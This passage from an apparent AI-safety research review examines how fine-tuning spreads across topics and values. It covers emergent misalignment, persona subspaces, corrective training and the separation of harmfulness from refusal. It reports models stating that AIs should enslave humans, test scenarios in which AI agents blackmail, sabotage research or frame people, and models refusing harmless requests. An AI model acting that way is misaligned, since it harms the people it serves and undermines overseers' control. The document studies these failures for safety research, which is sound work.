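The effects of training can spread to new topics or to other values, and factorization affects these two kinds of spread differently. If a model codes honesty the same way in medicine and in finance, honesty is factorized from topic, and training the model to lie about medicine should make it lie about finance too. In the four-case model, pushing the activation one unit along a concept's direction in one condition moves it PS units along the concept's direction in the other condition. So all of the push carries over in the factorized case, 0.6 of it in the distorted case, and none in the unabstract case.

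| How the model codes honesty and harmlessness | Spread to other topics | Spread to the other value |
|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular directions, the same in every topic | 1 | 0 |
| Directions with a cosine of 0.6, the same in every topic | 1 | 0.6 |
| Perpendicular directions, which are also perpendicular from topic to topic | 0 | 0 |

These figures are based on the assumption that training adds the same shift to every text. A model could instead learn to lie only when the topic is medicine, whatever the geometry of its value concepts. Still, the table shows why wide spread across topics is not in itself evidence of entangled values, since we would expect the same from a value that the model represents well.

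### Emergent misalignment

The best-known case of harmful training that spreads is emergent misalignment. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time on new coding tasks. But it also gave misaligned answers to 20 percent of a set of unrelated questions, such as asserting that AIs should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. The rate of misaligned answers rose to about 50 percent in GPT-4.1 and was close to zero in weaker models.

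The 20 percent figure comes from eight selected questions. Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the rate was 6 percent on 48 questions the researchers had fixed in advance.

Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had requested it for a purpose such as teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model responds to the apparent intent behind the code and not just to its content.

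How far misalignment spreads also depends on the format of the prompt. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on number sequences that GPT-4o itself had produced under instructions to be evil, which often contained numbers such as 666. The resulting model misbehaved most when the questions had the same format as the training data. The models trained on insecure code also gave more misaligned answers when they had to reply in a Python template. A developer who tested such a model only in ordinary conversation would underestimate its misalignment.

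A base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, also became misaligned after training on insecure code, so misalignment of this kind doesn't require prior safety training. The link between the behaviours can therefore arise from learning to predict text, as the overlap between kinds of value does in the base models Cho and colleagues studied.

### A subspace that exists before the harmful training

Several groups have looked inside the models for something these behaviours share. According to Betley and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues (2025) identified a "misalignment direction" in a model's activations and could reduce misaligned behaviour by ablating it. Arturi and colleagues (2025) reported that misaligned models share subspaces in their parameters, the weights that training changes.

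Nadaf asked whether such a structure exists before any harmful training. He ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the same responses twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as carefully cautious. Because the responses were identical, the difference in activations reflected how the speaker was described. For each of four domains, Nadaf kept the four directions that best captured this difference and called them a persona subspace.

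The four subspaces overlapped by 0.513 on a scale from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical). This is 657 times the overlap of random subspaces, but the ratio is so large mainly because random subspaces barely overlap in 5,120 dimensions. An overlap of 0.513 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, so the domains overlap substantially but are not interchangeable. About 82 percent of their common core lay outside the corresponding core for writing style.

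Nadaf then removed the subspace from the activations, or added it to them, and had another language model judge the answers:

| Intervention | Broadly misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Harmful fine-tuning alone | 27.7% |
| Fine-tuning with the persona subspace removed throughout | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuning with a random subspace removed throughout | 27.5% |
| No fine-tuning, persona subspace added at the highest dose in the planned range | 45.4% |
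| No fine-tuning, random vector of the same length added | 0% |

The removal seems to have kept the training from spreading to other behaviour, but the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give. Its score for that narrow behaviour fell from 0.902 to 0. The intervention may have prevented the model from learning to act recklessly at all, in which case it doesn't show that a narrow lesson can be kept while its spread is blocked. The random subspace was also a weak control, as random directions often are for ablation.

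Other evidence suggests that different kinds of harmful training affect a model through a common route. Fine-tuning three models separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice shifted their activations in much the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for matched random changes. This isn't the only route, though, because removing the subspace while the fine-tuned model answered eliminated only about 36 percent of the misalignment. All of these results come from a single base model.

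### Whether overlapping values explain the spread

Cho and colleagues propose that emergent misalignment and value entanglement have the same cause. On their account, harmful training affects several kinds of value at once because it alters or flips value directions that already lie close together, rather than acting on a special misalignment subspace. They had not tested this when they proposed it.

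Nadaf's results support the proposal's claim that the relevant structure exists before the harmful training, but they don't show that this structure consists of overlapping values. The persona subspace comes from contrasting reckless and cautious speakers, and a model could represent such speakers the same way in every domain while representing moral, grammatical and economic value separately. Measuring the angles between the persona subspace and Cho and colleagues' three value directions would be an easy first check.

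The control with requested insecure code is evidence against a broad version of the proposal. The requested code is of equally poor quality, so if poor workmanship overlapped with moral badness strongly enough to cause the spread, the control should have produced misalignment too. A narrower version, in which only moral values such as honesty and harmlessness overlap, is consistent with this result. But the result may not hold for every model. In Nadaf's experiments, models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time, and those trained on the educational version (the control) did so 4.5 to 8.0 percent of the time.

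The pattern across models doesn't fit the proposal well either. Emergent misalignment was worse in more capable models, but entanglement in ratings had almost no relation to model size and was absent from the large commercial models. This is only weak evidence against it, because the two studies mostly tested different models, and the commercial models' activations may be entangled even though their ratings aren't.

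Some of the spread may occur without any overlap between values. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026), researchers trained a model to misbehave on one of six synthetic tasks in a single domain. The misbehaviour spread further to other domains when the original model was more accurate at the task. They suggest that a model uses the same computations in every domain for a task it has learned well. Those computations would be factorized from topic, which could also help explain why stronger models show more emergent misalignment.

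A direct test would be to reduce the overlap between value directions in one copy of a model, leave another copy unchanged, and give both the same harmful training. If the proposal is right, the effects of that training should spread less in the first copy. The proposal also predicts that training on immoral behaviour will distort grammar ratings, which an explanation based on reckless personas gives little reason to expect. The reverse experiment, training on ungrammatical text and testing moral behaviour, would be less informative, because grammar seldom affected moral projections in Cho and colleagues' models.

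### Good training that spreads

If the effects of harmful training can spread beyond the domain trained on, the effects of corrective training might too. According to Betley and colleagues, *Persona features control emergent misalignment* (2025) found that further training on a small number of benign examples notably reduced misalignment, even when the examples came from a different narrow domain.

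Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, looked for training that would carry over to distant situations. They tested Claude models in fictional scenarios where an AI agent has a goal and could pursue it by blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. These are the average results for Claude Sonnet 4:

| Additional training data | Size | Misaligned behaviour |
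|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI doesn't take the unethical option | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| A larger set with reasons | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The advice data matched the largest set of similar scenarios with about 1/28 as much text, even though it shows the AI advising a person rather than acting for itself. It also produced the best overall result on a broader automated audit. Training on the similar scenarios lowered the misalignment rate but did not improve behaviour on held-out measures from such audits, so it mostly made the test less useful for detecting misalignment.

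In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's account of how Claude should act) and on stories about AIs that behave well. The stories were not about blackmail, but the rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 percent.

The advice data covered many parts of the constitution, and Claude rewrote each response to fit the relevant part. Without the rewriting, the misalignment rate was 19 percent. The study therefore shows that broad, careful training can improve behavior in situations very different from the training data, but not that training one value improves another. This makes the results different from a positive version of emergent misalignment, in which narrow training would have broad effects.

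*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), also from Anthropic, is less encouraging. It reports that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who report the best of many datasets and whose first attempt barely helped even on scenarios much like the training data. They also found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that its earlier safety training was tied partly to the Claude character.

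Both accounts describe behaviour and do not establish how the values are represented geometrically. Wide transfer could mean that several values share a direction, or that varied data trained many separate directions at once. Training could also have changed how later layers use representations that stayed the same. Narrow transfer could mean that a model represents a value differently in each context, or that it represents the value the same way throughout but learns to act on it only in some contexts. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to measure overlap and PS before training and check whether they predict which behaviours change.

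Developers can evidently target single failures, at least when good benchmarks exist. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods for ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy, one at a time. The best methods significantly reduced each failure, largely preserved general ability, and also worked on a held-out benchmark and in longer audits. If values are factorized, though, fixing one failure should preserve general ability and also leave the other failures alone. Measuring each fix's effect on the other nine would show whether the failures are independent.

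### Harmfulness and refusal

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a direction for harmfulness that is distinct from the direction for refusal. Steering along the harmfulness direction can make a model treat a harmless instruction as harmful, whereas steering along the refusal direction tends to make it refuse without reversing its judgment of harm. Zhao and colleagues also point out that a model may internally judge a request harmless and still refuse it. This matters for safety training, much of which rewards a model for refusing harmful requests on the assumption that refusing and recognizing harm occur together.

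The separation seems to extend to some newer models, but not uniformly. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine of only 0.16 between the two directions in GPT-OSS, a model that reasons before it answers. In a comparison of four models, refusal depended specifically on harm in two, though the evidence for one of these was only correlational. Refusal depended on broad moral content in the third model, and the result for the fourth was unclear. A model like the third might refuse to discuss a betrayal that injures nobody.

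For safety training, this means that a change in a model's refusal rate does not show that its concept of harm has improved or been lost. Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning which changed what models refused had little effect on their internal judgments of harm. Developers should therefore measure refusal and the concept of harm separately. They can also use the harmfulness representation to detect unsafe text. A detector based on it did about as well as, or better than, Llama Guard 3 8B, a model trained specifically for that task.

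### Training for a chosen geometry

*HARC* (2026) proposes fine-tuning a model to couple its harmfulness and refusal directions, so that recognizing harm leads more reliably to refusal. The paper reports that the cosine between the two directions varies with depth, and that they diverge most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B. It also reports that the fine-tuning improves safety with no loss of general ability.

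Coupling is deliberate entanglement and has the same drawback. If the model's concept of harm also responds to unpleasant wording, linking it more tightly to refusal would make the model refuse more harmless requests. A convincing test would therefore include harmless requests about distressing subjects and check whether the harmfulness direction still works as an independent detector after the coupling.

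Another proposal is to anchor a concept such as harmfulness by assigning it a fixed direction before or early in training, then penalizing the model whenever examples of the concept lie elsewhere. The hope is that related concepts would form around the anchor, so that nobody would have to search for them afterwards. Zeng and Wang imposed structure with a geometric penalty, which improved inference on the reversal task but also gave the model information about the answers. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a related method that confines dual-use knowledge to modules that developers can switch off. Values are probably harder to confine, because a model needs them in almost every conversation.

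A model may not rely on the direction developers assign. After Nadaf edited a model's weights to clear the persona subspace, about 97 percent of the structure still lay inside it, and adding the subspace to the activations brought back the misalignment at the same dose as before. Blocking the subspace in the weight updates during training also made almost no difference (26.6 percent of answers were misaligned, compared with 26.7 percent), although blocking it in the activations had prevented misalignment entirely. Nadaf also cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt (2026) in which steering a model away from the persona direction during training raised misalignment from 24 to 51 percent. Drake and Eberstadt think the model learned to compensate for the steering. Their result comes from one training run per condition, but it is a reason to test each method of constraint separately.

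Constraining training can also remove a useful ability. In another experiment, Nadaf kept training from changing the weights along directions that harmful fine-tuning typically uses. This modestly reduced the model's preference for misaligned answers, but its score for portraying a bad character on request fell from 9.31 to 3.50. With a random constraint, the score was 9.56. The loss would affect novelists and might affect safety teams that use the model to write examples of misconduct.

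To show that anchoring helps, researchers could train three copies of a model on the same data, one with anchors, one with the same penalty but randomly assigned labels, and one with no penalty. They would first check the geometry on new acts and topics, because the penalty can guarantee it only for the training texts. Then they would intervene on the anchored directions to see whether the model uses them. Finally, they would give each copy the same narrow harmful training and, in a separate run, the same narrow beneficial training, and measure every value after each run.

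Suppose anchoring reduced how much harmful training on honesty spreads to harmlessness, from 0.6 to 0.1. In the linear model, the spread of beneficial training would fall by the same amount, and developers would have to train each value separately. Whether that is an improvement depends on the pair of concepts. Separating moral value from grammar does no harm, because no one wants training on one to affect the other. But separating cruelty from unfairness could remove a connection that the model needs to explain why some unfair acts are also cruel.
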